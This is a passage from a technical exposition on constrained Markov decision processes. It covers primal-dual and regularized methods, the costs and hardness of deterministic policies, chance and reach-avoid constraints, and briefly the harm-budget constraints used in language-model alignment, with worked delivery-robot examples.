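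$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left((0.04\lambda-6)/\tau\right)}.$$

This is a single number for every price, and it changes smoothly.

| Price of a failure | Best $p$ without entropy | Best $p$ with $\tau=0.1$ | Best $p$ with $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | above 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 150 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0 | below 0.01 | 0.12 |

At a penalty of 150, the entropy bonus happens to select the policy that the 98% limit requires. A 99% limit requires $p=1/4$, so the penalty has to move from the old tie at 150 to about 177.5 for $\tau=1$ or 152.7 for $\tau=0.1$. At the new penalty, $p=1/4$ is the only optimum.

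The entropy bonus also changes the problem. Suppose a third route always gets the robot there but takes 12 minutes. Without the bonus, the robot never uses it, since the safe route takes 10. With $\tau=1$, the robot takes the 12-minute route about 14% as often as the 10-minute one. A smaller $\tau$ wastes less time but makes the policy more sensitive to the penalty weight. In the version with five identical districts, randomizing in one district is enough, but the bonus leads the robot to randomize in all five.

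Ding and colleagues add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier to the Lagrangian. They prove that the result has a unique saddle point, a policy and a multiplier that are each optimal against the other. The last policy their method produces approaches the saddle point's policy, so earlier policies don't need to be averaged. The method needs about $1/\epsilon^6$ iterations to bring both the reward error and the constraint violation within a small $\epsilon$. An engineer who can't accept even a small violation can tighten the limit slightly before training.

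They also propose a method that leaves the problem unchanged. Each iteration takes a trial step in both the policy and the multiplier, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the slopes at the trial point. Each variable's update therefore accounts for the other's likely change, which damps the oscillation. The method converges much faster in theory, but the proof assumes that all optimal policies share the same state-visit frequencies and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The speed also depends on a constant that, according to Lu and colleagues, can be arbitrarily large.

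In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating and its last policy broke the limit. Both new methods met the limit. The regularized method ended with a slightly lower reward, as expected from the entropy bonus.

### Operator splitting

In *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) get a single policy without an entropy bonus. They separate the MDP from its constraints and alternate between the two. Each round starts from a reference point, and a quadratic penalty discourages large moves from it.

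In the robot example, $p$ is the only variable, the step size is 0.05 and the reference point starts at 0. Each fast trip saves 6 minutes, so the first half of each round moves $p$ up from the reference point by $6\times0.05=0.3$. In the first round, this takes $p$ to 0.3. The second half doubles the move, which gives 0.6, and replaces the result with the nearest value within the limit, 0.5. The reference point then shifts by the difference between 0.5 and 0.3, to 0.2. In the second round, the first half moves $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5. Doubling the move gives 0.8, and the nearest allowed value is again 0.5. Both halves now give 0.5, so the method stops at the fair coin.

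The final gap between $p$ and the reference point is 0.3. Dividing it by the step size also gives the penalty, which is 6 minutes per fast trip, or 150 minutes per failure.

The quadratic penalty makes each round's solution unique, and its effect on the final answer disappears because the reference point moves. If no policy can meet the limits, the method detects this and finds a policy that violates them as little as possible. Its main drawback is that it requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

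### How fast the last policy converges

Results about the last policy are fairly new. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes primal-dual methods from 2002 and 2012 that use nested loops and guarantee convergence only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes.

Lu and colleagues' results from October 2026 are among the strongest so far. Their method adjusts the multipliers while training policies with an entropy bonus, then fixes the multipliers and trains one final policy with them. The entropy bonus ensures that only one policy is optimal for the final multipliers, so training can recover it. Without the bonus, this last step would be an example of the scalarization fallacy.

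The table compares how quickly the work grows as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lu and colleagues measure work in policy gradient evaluations.

| Method | Work required | Extra work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price change | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times |
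| The same, from a well-trained starting policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |
| The same, with two policy updates per price change | $1/\epsilon^{2.75}$ | 7 times |
| Lu and colleagues, policy trained almost fully at each price | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times |

These methods still assume that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare. But Lu and colleagues don't assume, as many earlier results do, that every state has some chance of being the starting state. That assumption fails for a delivery robot that always leaves from the same depot.

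### Multipliers in language-model training

Researchers also use multipliers to train language models, for example to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harmfulness of its replies within a set limit. The policy here is the model's probability distribution over replies to a prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025) that popular primal-dual methods often fail to converge on such problems. They developed an iterative alternative and tested it on two human preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

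These objectives usually include a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $r$ scores helpfulness and $c$ scores harm, the best policy for a fixed multiplier is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

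where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives a formula of this form and describes it as tilting the reference model towards replies with a high net reward.

The KL penalty removes the tie. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that the penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so the constrained problem has only one optimal policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the formula to compute the best multiplier first and then solves a single unconstrained problem, an approach that fails for the robot.

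Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, equally likely under the reference model. The first has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm of 1, and the second scores 0 on both. The harm budget is 0.2, so the model should give the first reply with probability 0.2. Without the KL penalty, the right multiplier is 1, and every policy gets the same penalized score. With the KL penalty, the right multiplier is about 1.69 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 1.14 for $\beta=0.1$, and in both cases the only optimal policy gives the first reply with probability 0.2.

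But when $\beta$ is small, the replies' penalized scores are nearly tied, so a small error in the multiplier can change the policy substantially. If the multiplier is 0.1 too low, the probability of the harmful reply rises from 0.20 to 0.23 with $\beta=0.5$, and to 0.40 with $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ makes the result more stable, but also keeps the model closer to the reference model, even when that is undesirable.

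Uniqueness also applies to the probabilities of replies, whereas training adjusts the weights of a neural network. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the objective is not concave in those weights, so practical algorithms go back to alternating between updates to the policy and updates to the multipliers. Zhang and colleagues prove that methods based on the dual problem can find the optimal constrained policy up to a gap that depends on which distributions the network can represent.

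## The case for deterministic policies

An engineer may accept that the constrained optimum requires randomization and still prefer a robot with a deterministic policy. A deterministic policy is a table with one action for each state. With five districts, the table has five lines, so the operator can read all of it and a cheap controller can carry it out.

### What determinism makes easier

Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, give several reasons to prefer policies that never randomize and use little memory. Randomization makes runs hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging. It is unpopular in medicine and in product design, where every copy of a product should have the same design. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, adds the example of a self-driving car that changes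 lanes at random, and notes that deterministic policies help several agents coordinate.

The advantage is clearest in testing. Suppose a software fault makes the robot take the fast route on 55% of trips instead of the intended 50%. Over 400 trips, the share of fast ones has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so some doubt would remain about whether the randomization is faulty. If a deterministic policy prescribes the safe route in district 3, a single fast trip there reveals a fault.

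Other arguments for deterministic policies are weaker. Pseudorandom numbers can make a randomized policy reproducible. A randomized policy is also no harder to verify on paper, because the expected costs of any stationary policy, randomized or not, come from a system of linear equations. The main engineering reasons to prefer a deterministic policy are therefore that the finished device is simpler and easier to test. What to tell the people affected by the decisions is a separate question.

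### What determinism costs

In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent that gives up randomization can lose as much as the difference between the best and worst policies. The delivery robot can lose almost as much. If the operator requires a 96.1% chance of arrival, the robot can take the fast route on 97.5% of trips and average 4.15 minutes. The only deterministic policy that meets the requirement takes 10 minutes, the longest of any policy. As the required chance falls towards 96%, the loss approaches 6 minutes, the difference between the two routes.

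The loss is often much smaller. With one binding limit, some optimal policy is a weighted average of two deterministic policies that differ in a single state, one within the limit and one beyond it. Let $V_1$ be the value of the policy within the limit, $V_2$ the value of the other, and $\alpha$ the weight on the first. The optimum is then worth $\alpha V_1+(1-\alpha)V_2$, and settling for the policy within the limit costs

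$$(1-\alpha)(V_2-V_1).$$

The loss is small if changing the action in that one state has little effect on the total. For a robot with $m$ equally busy districts, identical routes and a 98% limit, the best deterministic policy loses nothing when $m$ is even and $3/m$ minutes when $m$ is odd. With 101 districts, the loss is about 0.03 minutes.

Randomizing in few states is not enough by itself. The original robot randomizes in only one state, but the outcome depends entirely on the choice it makes there.

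A similar bound holds when the objective and the limits combine totals with different discount factors, as in production problems with several time scales. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, the number of actions that randomization adds to some optimal policy is then at most the number of limits, and that policy becomes deterministic and stationary after some step.

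### Repairing a deterministic schedule

*Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* measures the loss in a realistic problem. Four roadside units in Kuwait City serve passing vehicles, and each can save energy by sleeping for an hour at a time. At most 1% of vehicles may wait more than 100 milliseconds for service. A vehicle that arrives at a sleeping unit has a 7% chance of waiting longer than that, so at most a seventh of all vehicles may arrive at a sleeping unit.

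As with the delivery robot, tuning a penalty can produce only the policies at the corners of the trade-off. At the second intersection, two neighbouring corners have violation rates of 1.04% and 0.32%. The first exceeds the allowance, so an engineer who relies on the penalty has to accept the second and leave about two thirds of the allowance unused. Randomizing between the two schedules would use all of it, but the study describes a randomized schedule as undesirable for infrastructure.

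It instead repairs the schedule that slightly breaks the limit, cancelling sleep decisions one at a time and replaying the recorded traffic after each change until the schedule complies. It then tries swapping pairs of decisions to save more energy. Because the result depends on the order of cancellation, the procedure tries five ordering rules and keeps the best schedule. The second intersection needed one cancellation and the fourth needed 28. On the recorded traffic, every final schedule came within 0.036 percentage points of the 1% limit.

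Each unit had 480 states, few enough that the randomized optimum could also be computed by linear programming. That policy randomized in exactly one state at every intersection. The table compares energy savings, measured relative to a unit that never sleeps.

| Intersection | Randomized optimum | Repaired deterministic schedule | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.30% | 38.30% | 0.00 |
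| 2 | 38.38% | 37.84% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 37.93% | 36.20% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 53.92% | 52.01% | 1.91 |

The average loss is about 1 percentage point. Determinism may account for only part of this, since the repair procedure doesn't necessarily find the best deterministic schedule. The comparison also relies on a traffic model estimated from only five days of data. Under that model, the repaired schedules at the third and fourth intersections have violation rates of 1.08% and 1.70%, although they stay below 1% on the recorded traffic. The study allows the randomized optimum the same violation rates, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure the loss at exactly 1%.

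### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

A repair procedure would be unnecessary if engineers could easily compute the best deterministic policy. The linear program can't do this directly, because nothing in it prevents two actions in the same state from both having positive shares. We can rule that out by adding a yes-or-no variable $d(s,a)$ for each state and action:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=1,\qquad x(s,a)\le d(s,a),\qquad d(s,a)\in\{0,1\}.$$

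Requiring a deterministic policy limits each state to one action. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially long to solve. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) used mixed-integer programming to find optimal deterministic policies where earlier methods could find only randomized ones. Their method also handles several discount factors. They knew of no practical algorithm for that case when randomized policies are allowed, so restricting the search to deterministic policies made the problem easier.

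Such programs can work well in practice. Delgrange and colleagues' test problems often had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies, too many to list, but their software still approximated the trade-off curves for models with tens of thousands of states.

A small change to the robot's districts shows why the problem is difficult. Suppose the five districts place 12, 19, 23, 31 and 35 orders a day, for a total of 120. A 98% limit allows 60 fast trips. No set of districts has exactly 60 orders, so the best choice is the pair with 23 and 35, which gives 58 fast trips and an average time of 7.1 minutes. We can find this by checking all 32 sets, but every additional district doubles the number of sets.

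Finding a deterministic policy is NP-complete even with two objectives, whereas finding a randomized one takes polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. A problem is NP-complete if, among other things, a proposed answer is easy to check but no polynomial-time method of finding one is known. Delgrange and colleagues show that the deterministic case is this hard by starting from another NP-complete problem, subset sum, which is to decide whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target. They turn any such problem into an MDP with two goals. Each number becomes a state, which the process enters with probability proportional to that number, and the agent then sends the process to one goal or the other. The minimum probabilities set for the two goals add up to 1, so a deterministic policy can meet both only if the numbers whose states it sends to one of the goals add up to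 the target exactly.

### The Hamiltonian-cycle reduction

The search is hard even when the environment involves no chance. Eugene Feinberg proved this in 2000, in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Deciding whether a network of one-way links has such a route is another NP-complete problem. Szepesvári gives a short version of the reduction:

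1. Turn each of the network's $N$ points into a state, and each link out of a point into an action that leads to the next point with certainty.
2. Choose a starting state $s_0$. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves $s_0$, and 0 at all other times.
3. A deterministic policy always leaves a state by the same link, so it fixes the whole route. If the agent first returns to $s_0$ after $m$ steps, it returns every $m$ steps from then on, and its discounted total is

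$$1+\gamma^m+\gamma^{2m}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

4. The agent can't visit any other state twice before it returns, since it would then repeat the same loop forever and never reach $s_0$. So $m$ is at most $N$, and it equals $N$ only if the route visits every state.

The table shows the possible totals for a network with four points, no links from a point to itself and a discount factor of 1/2.

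| First return to the start | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| after 2 steps | 4/3 |
| after 3 steps | 8/7 |
| after 4 steps (a Hamiltonian cycle) | 16/15 |
| never | 1 |

Every return time gives a different total, so a deterministic policy earns exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. Two limits, one setting this value as the minimum reward and the other as the maximum, can restrict policies to this exact total. A fast method for deciding whether any deterministic policy meets both limits would therefore also quickly decide whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists. If the problem also has an objective, one limit is enough, because we can minimize the total while keeping it at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ and check whether the minimum equals that threshold.

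When policies can be randomized, the total no longer determines the route. Suppose the agent returns to $s_0$ after two steps with probability 1/4 and otherwise never returns. Its total $V$ satisfies $V=1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14V$, so $V=16/15$ even though the agent follows no Hamiltonian cycle. A linear program can find such a policy quickly, but the policy does not show whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

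Feinberg also showed that problems with several discount factors are NP-hard when the policy must be stationary, even if it may randomize.

### Approximation algorithms

These proofs depend on exact thresholds. In a network with 20 points and a discount factor of 1/2, the totals for a Hamiltonian cycle and a loop that misses one point differ by about one millionth. Engineers rarely need such precision, so an algorithm that comes close to the best deterministic policy may be good enough.

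McMahan published such an algorithm in 2024, for problems with one limit and a fixed number of steps $H$. It either correctly reports that no deterministic policy meets the limit, or returns one that stays within the budget and has a value of at least $V^*-\epsilon$. Here $V^*$ is the value of the best deterministic policy, which may use memory. The running time is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3}{\epsilon^3},$$

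where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. If rewards are never negative, a variant guarantees a value of at least $(1-\epsilon)V^*$, and its running time depends only on the logarithm of the reward range.

Working backwards from the last step, which solves ordinary MDPs, fails here because the best choice in one district depends on how much of the failure budget the others use. McMahan therefore reverses the problem and minimizes the cost of achieving a required value. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a new requirement to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new requirements meets the current one. It then remembers the requirement for the state it reaches, so the policy is deterministic but not stationary.

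For the robot with five equal districts, the value is the time saved relative to the safe route. A required average saving of 2.4 minutes becomes a requirement of 6 minutes in two districts and none in the other three. These requirements give the best deterministic policy found earlier.

Dividing the requirement can itself be as hard as subset sum. The algorithm avoids this by rounding requirements down to multiples of a small step. Lowering a requirement never raises the cost of meeting it, so the rounding doesn't push the policy over budget. It does reduce the value, but by at most $\epsilon$ in total if the step is $\epsilon/(H(S+1)+1)$.

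This settled a question that had been open for almost 25 years, but the guarantee is only relative to the best deterministic policy. It doesn't recover the reward lost by ruling out randomization, so the original robot would still take the safe route every time. The worst-case running time is also enormous. With 100 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the expression above is $2\times10^{20}$. McMahan describes a faster version, and typical problems may need far less time than the worst case.

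With two or more limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them all is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows small violations. Its algorithm rounds budgets instead of values and finds a policy that has a value of at least $V^*$ and exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of limits is fixed and the costs aren't too large. If the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, however, even finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of all the limits can be NP-hard. For continuous states, under smoothness conditions, the policy's value may also fall short of the best value by $\epsilon$.

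An engineer can allow for the violation by setting a stricter limit in advance. With a 2% failure limit and an $\epsilon$ of 0.4 percentage points, the algorithm could return the policy with three fast districts, which fails on 2.4% of trips. If the engineer sets the limit at 1.6% instead, the returned policy will fail on at most 2% of trips. The value guarantee then applies to the best deterministic policy under the stricter limit.

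### When the environment acts as the coin

As the temperature reading example showed, using only deterministic policies loses nothing if the environment is random enough. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves this for atomless discounted problems with bounded rewards. In a finite MDP, deterministic policies produce only finitely many combinations of totals, and randomization adds the combinations between them, which deterministic policies in an atomless MDP can achieve without randomizing.

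To see why, suppose the robot takes the fast route when the temperature is above some cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the robot goes from always taking the fast route to never taking it. Its average time changes continuously, so some cutoff gives each value from 4 to 10 minutes. With two totals, such as time and failures, varying a single cutoff produces only a curve of combinations, which may not include the required one, so the rule may need a more complicated set of temperatures. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the argument to any finite number of totals by induction. They also show that Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a classical result about measures, is a special case of their result with only one step.

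A policy that uses the environment's noise can do as well as one that flips a coin, even when the noise affects the outcome. Suppose the fast route fails on 8% of trips on the coldest days and the failure rate falls steadily to zero on the warmest, so that the average is still 4%.

| When the robot takes the fast route | Average time | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| On a fair coin toss | 7 minutes | 2% |
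| On the coldest half of days | 7 minutes | 3% |
| On the middle half of days | 7 minutes | 2% |
| On the warmest half of days | 7 minutes | 1% |
| On the warmest 71% of days | 5.8 minutes | 2% |

Taking the fast route on the middle half of days gives exactly the same averages as flipping the coin. The last rule is the constrained optimum. It does better than flipping the coin because it uses the temperature as information about the risk as well as a source of randomness.

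Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, use the theorem to show that an optimal deterministic policy exists in a broad class of constrained problems, including some with unbounded rewards, such as models of consumption and investment. They first prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some randomized stationary policy is optimal. They then "purify" this policy, replacing it with a deterministic one that has the same expected totals.

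A rule based on temperature also keeps some of the engineering benefits, because an engineer can reproduce every decision and check it against the rule if the robot logs each reading. However, an unusually cold or warm year changes how often the robot takes the fast route. Real sensors have finite resolution, so their readings are never atomless, but the loss can be tiny. If the temperature has no effect on either route and the sensor has 1,001 equally likely readings, the best deterministic policy is only 0.003 minutes slower than flipping the coin.

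## Does the constraint bound an average, a probability of arrival or the cost of a run?

The cart's owner limits an average, the expected number of crossings. The delivery robot's operator limits a probability, the chance that a trip fails. An operator could also limit the cost of individual runs, for example by requiring that at least 95% of trips use no more than 5 units of battery charge. In the table, $C$ is the total cost of a run.

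| Constraint | What it limits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint | the average cost over possible runs | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ |
| Reach-avoid constraint | the probability of missing the goal or entering a forbidden state | $\Pr(\text{failure})\le\delta$ |
| Chance constraint | the probability that a run costs more than its budget | $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$ |

Reach-avoid constraints turn out to be expected-cost constraints in disguise. Chance constraints are not, unless the agent keeps track of what it has spent.

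### Turning a probability of arrival into an average

A probability of success, like the delivery robot's probability of arrival, is the average of an indicator, a score that is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. But the linear program needs rewards for single steps, and a run that reaches its goal may already have failed by passing through a forbidden state.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, deal with this by adding a marker $b$ to the state. It is 1 while the run is still undecided, changes to 2 if the agent reaches the goal, and changes to 0 if the agent enters a forbidden state first. Once the marker is 0 or 2, it never changes again. We can therefore pay a reward of 1 for the move from $b=1$ to $b=2$, which happens at most once per run. In terms of the current state $s$ and action $a$, the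 reward is

$$r_1\big((s,b),a\big)=\begin{cases}\Pr(\text{next state is a goal}\mid s,a)&\text{if } b=1,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a run that does not start at a goal, the expected total of $r_1$ is the probability of success, so the linear program applies to a process with at most three times as many states. The marker isn't needed if every run stops at the first goal or forbidden state, as the delivery robot's runs do.

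The total must be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arrival ten steps after the start counts for only $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$, so a robot that always arrives then would appear to miss a 98% threshold. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses a long-run average instead. If the agent stays at the goal forever after arriving and receives a reward of 1 for every step there, the long-run average reward equals the probability of arrival.

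A constraint that looks like a limit on a probability can limit something else. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up using constraints and no reward. Their "episode probability constraint" limits the discounted share of steps on which an event occurs, rather than the probability that it occurs during a run. A robot whose body touches the floor for one step in every 100-step run has an undiscounted share of 1%, yet it touches the floor on every run. The two limits are equivalent when set to 0, as they are for floor contact in the paper. For falls, the researchers end the run when the robot falls and check its state at the last step, which does limit the probability of ever falling.

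### Why a limit on the cost of a run is different

Suppose a trip has two legs, and on each leg the robot can take a toll road for 1 euro or a free road. The operator wants to limit the probability of paying more than 1 euro in total. Here are three ways the robot could use a fair coin to choose its roads.

| Rule | Total toll | Probability of paying more than 1 euro |
|---|---|---|
| Toss once and take the same kind of road on both legs | 0 or 2, equally likely | 50% |
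| Toss again for each leg | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 25% |
| Toss for the first leg and take the other kind of road on the second | always 1 | 0% |

Under all three rules, the robot takes each road on each leg with probability 1/2. The rules therefore have the same occupancy measure and the same average toll of 1 euro, but they differ in their probability of exceeding the budget. So no formula, linear or not, can compute that probability from the occupancy measure alone.

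The set of acceptable policies may also not be convex. Taking the toll road only on the first leg always costs 1 euro, and so does taking it only on the second. The stationary policy halfway between these two chooses by coin toss on each leg and costs 2 euros on a quarter of its runs. With a 10% limit, it is unacceptable even though both original policies are acceptable. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, name this lack of convexity as one of the main reasons why chance constraints are hard to handle.

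The best action can depend on the run's cost so far, even if the agent only wants to stay within its budget. Haase and Kiefer (2014) give an example in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, restated here with a robot that has a battery of 5 units. The first part of its trip uses 1 or 3 units with equal probability. The robot then chooses between a level road, which uses 3 units, and a hilly shortcut, which uses 1 or 6 units with equal probability.

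If the robot has used 1 unit, it takes the level road, which brings the total to 4 and is certain to keep it within budget. If it has used 3 units, the level road would bring the total to 6 and exceed the budget, so it takes the shortcut, which might not. This policy keeps the robot within budget on 75% of trips. A robot that ignores how much charge it has used stays within budget on only 50%, whether it always takes the same road or chooses at random.

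Minimizing average consumption doesn't help here. The level road requires 3 units on average and the shortcut 3.5, so a robot following this rule always takes the level road. Over the whole trip, the robot then uses 5 units on average and exceeds the budget half the time. The better rule has a higher average, 5.25 units per trip.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

A chance constraint on the cost of a run can be turned into a reach-avoid constraint by adding the cost so far to the state and treating over-budget states as forbidden. The resulting process is larger, but the constraint on it is an expected-cost constraint, because every reach-avoid constraint is one.

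In the toll example, the second leg splits into two states, one for robots that have paid nothing and one for robots that have paid 1 euro. A robot exceeds the budget if it takes the toll road after paying 1 euro, which happens with probability 1/2, 1/4 and 0 under the three rules. The occupancy measure of this larger process differs between the rules, and the limit on the probability of exceeding the budget is linear in that measure.

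Tracking a run's cost multiplies the number of states. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is $B$, each original state needs a copy for every amount from 0 to $B$. One more state can represent all runs that are over budget. A process with 1,000 states and a budget of 50 euros, counted in cents, grows to about 5 million states. A separate 50-euro budget for a second kind of cost raises this to about 25 billion.

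Coarser units reduce the number of states. Lu and Yi round the budget down and every charge up, so any policy that passes the rounded test also meets the original limit. But a policy that meets the original limit can fail the rounded test. If the unit is 1 euro, ten charges of 1.01 euros add up to 10.10 euros but count as 20. With discounted costs, the agent also has to track the time, because a later charge uses up less of the budget. Lu and Yi stop counting once the remaining discounted costs are too small to matter.

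With the cost so far in the state, an engineer can also penalize runs that go over budget instead of solving a linear program. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, calculate a penalty that is certain to be large enough. Let $V_{\text{free}}$ be the best value without any limit and $V_{\text{never}}$ the best value if no run may exceed the budget $d$. A run that exceeds it loses $\lambda$ times its cost, which is more than $\lambda d$. The best penalized policy must do at least as well as the policy that never pays a penalty, so

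$$V_{\text{free}}-\lambda d\,\Pr(C>d)\ge V_{\text{never}}.$$

Any $\lambda$ of at least $(V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{never}})/(\delta d)$ therefore keeps the probability of an overrun within $\delta$.

This guarantees that the policy meets the limit, but another policy that meets it may be better. For the original delivery robot, the same argument gives a fixed penalty of $6/0.02=300$ minutes per failed trip. With that penalty, the robot always takes the safe route, even though choosing by a fair coin is faster. Jiang and colleagues also prove that with a suitable penalty that does not depend on the size of the cost, the penalized optimum is optimal for some tolerance $\delta$. The penalty determines that tolerance, which may not be the one the operator wants.

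### When the limits disagree

Suppose a run costs 0 with probability 95% and 30 with probability 5%. This distribution breaks the limit "at most 1 on average", because its average is 1.5, but it meets the limit "at most 1 with probability 95%". Other distributions meet the first limit and break the second.

| Cost of a run | Average | Probability of costing at most 1 | Average at most 1? | At most 1 with probability 95%? |
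|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with probability 95%, otherwise 30 | 1.5 | 95% | no | yes |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 50% | yes | no |
| 0 with probability 97%, otherwise 30 | 0.9 | 97% | yes | yes |
| always 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% | no | no |

Neither limit is stricter in general. A limit on the average allows frequent small overruns if other runs have low enough costs. A chance constraint ignores the size of an overrun. If the cost in the first row were 30,000 instead of 30, the average would rise to 1,500, but the row would still satisfy the chance constraint. An operator concerned about the size of overruns can limit the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-d,0)]$. Jiang and colleagues also handle this limit by adding the cost so far to the state. In the first row, the expected excess is 1.45 with a cost of 30 and about 1,500 with a cost of 30,000.

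Markov's inequality connects the two kinds of limit when costs are never negative. Runs that cost more than $d$ contribute at least $d\Pr(C>d)$ to the average, so

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

An engineer who keeps the average cost at or below $\delta d$ therefore also satisfies the chance constraint, without tracking the cost so far. For "at most 1 with probability 95%", the average must be at most 0.05. The run in the first row satisfies the chance constraint with an average 30 times as high. The inequality is cautious because it uses only the average. A run that costs slightly more than 1 with a probability slightly above 5%, and nothing otherwise, violates the chance constraint even though its average is barely above 0.05.

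Lu and Yi measured how much this caution reduces the return on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points and a battery. The discounted overload of the power lines could exceed a budget of 0.3 with probability at most 15%. By Markov's inequality, keeping the average overload at or below 0.045 guarantees this. With the transition probabilities known, the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.464. The best mixture of policies under the stricter average constraint had a return of 4.455, which is 0.2% lower.

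The difference was much larger when the algorithms estimated the transition probabilities from samples. Using the chance constraint directly, Lu and Yi's algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per state-action pair, and found the best deterministic policy in all 60 with 5,000. The version based on Markov's inequality returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000, because it couldn't confirm that any policy met the stricter limit.

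### Staying safe for a whole run

Many safety requirements don't involve reaching a goal. The agent only has to stay out of forbidden states for the whole run with at least a given probability, say 98%. Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint. Here it counts as a reach-avoid constraint because it limits the probability of entering a forbidden state rather than an accumulated cost.

A limit at each separate step is much weaker. If a run has 100 steps and each is unsafe with probability 2%, the probability that the run is unsafe at some point can be anywhere from 2% to 100%. It is 2% if the same runs are unsafe at every step, and 87% if the steps are independent.

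The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Allowing each step a 0.02% chance of being unsafe is therefore enough to guarantee a 98% chance that all 100 steps are safe. The sum is also the expected number of unsafe steps, so the union bound is Markov's inequality applied to that number with a threshold of 1.

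The bound can be very loose because it counts an unsafe run once for every step the run stays unsafe. If unsafe runs typically stay unsafe for 10 steps, an engineer who allows a total of 2% gets a true failure probability of only 0.2%, and the policy is probably slower or more expensive than it needs to be.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the bound, which sums the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, can rank two policies in the wrong order. One policy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe, so its sum is 0.3. The other becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2, so its sum is 0.2. A method that penalizes the sum therefore ranks the second policy higher, however large the penalty, even though that policy fails twice as often.

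The method avoids the bound by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the agent enters a forbidden state, so its expected value at the end is the probability of a safe run. To find the right penalty for failure, the method repeatedly halves an interval, then randomizes between the policies found at its two ends to meet the limit exactly. The bound on the remaining loss halves with each step.

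The table compares this with an earlier method based on the union bound. In the vehicle problems, a vehicle moves under random disturbances and the numbers are costs. In the fishery problem, the aim is to catch as much fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping at least 13 units alive throughout. A dash means Schmid and colleagues give no figure.

| Problem | Required probability of a safe run | Union bound used to choose and check the policy | Union bound used only to choose it | One-bit state |
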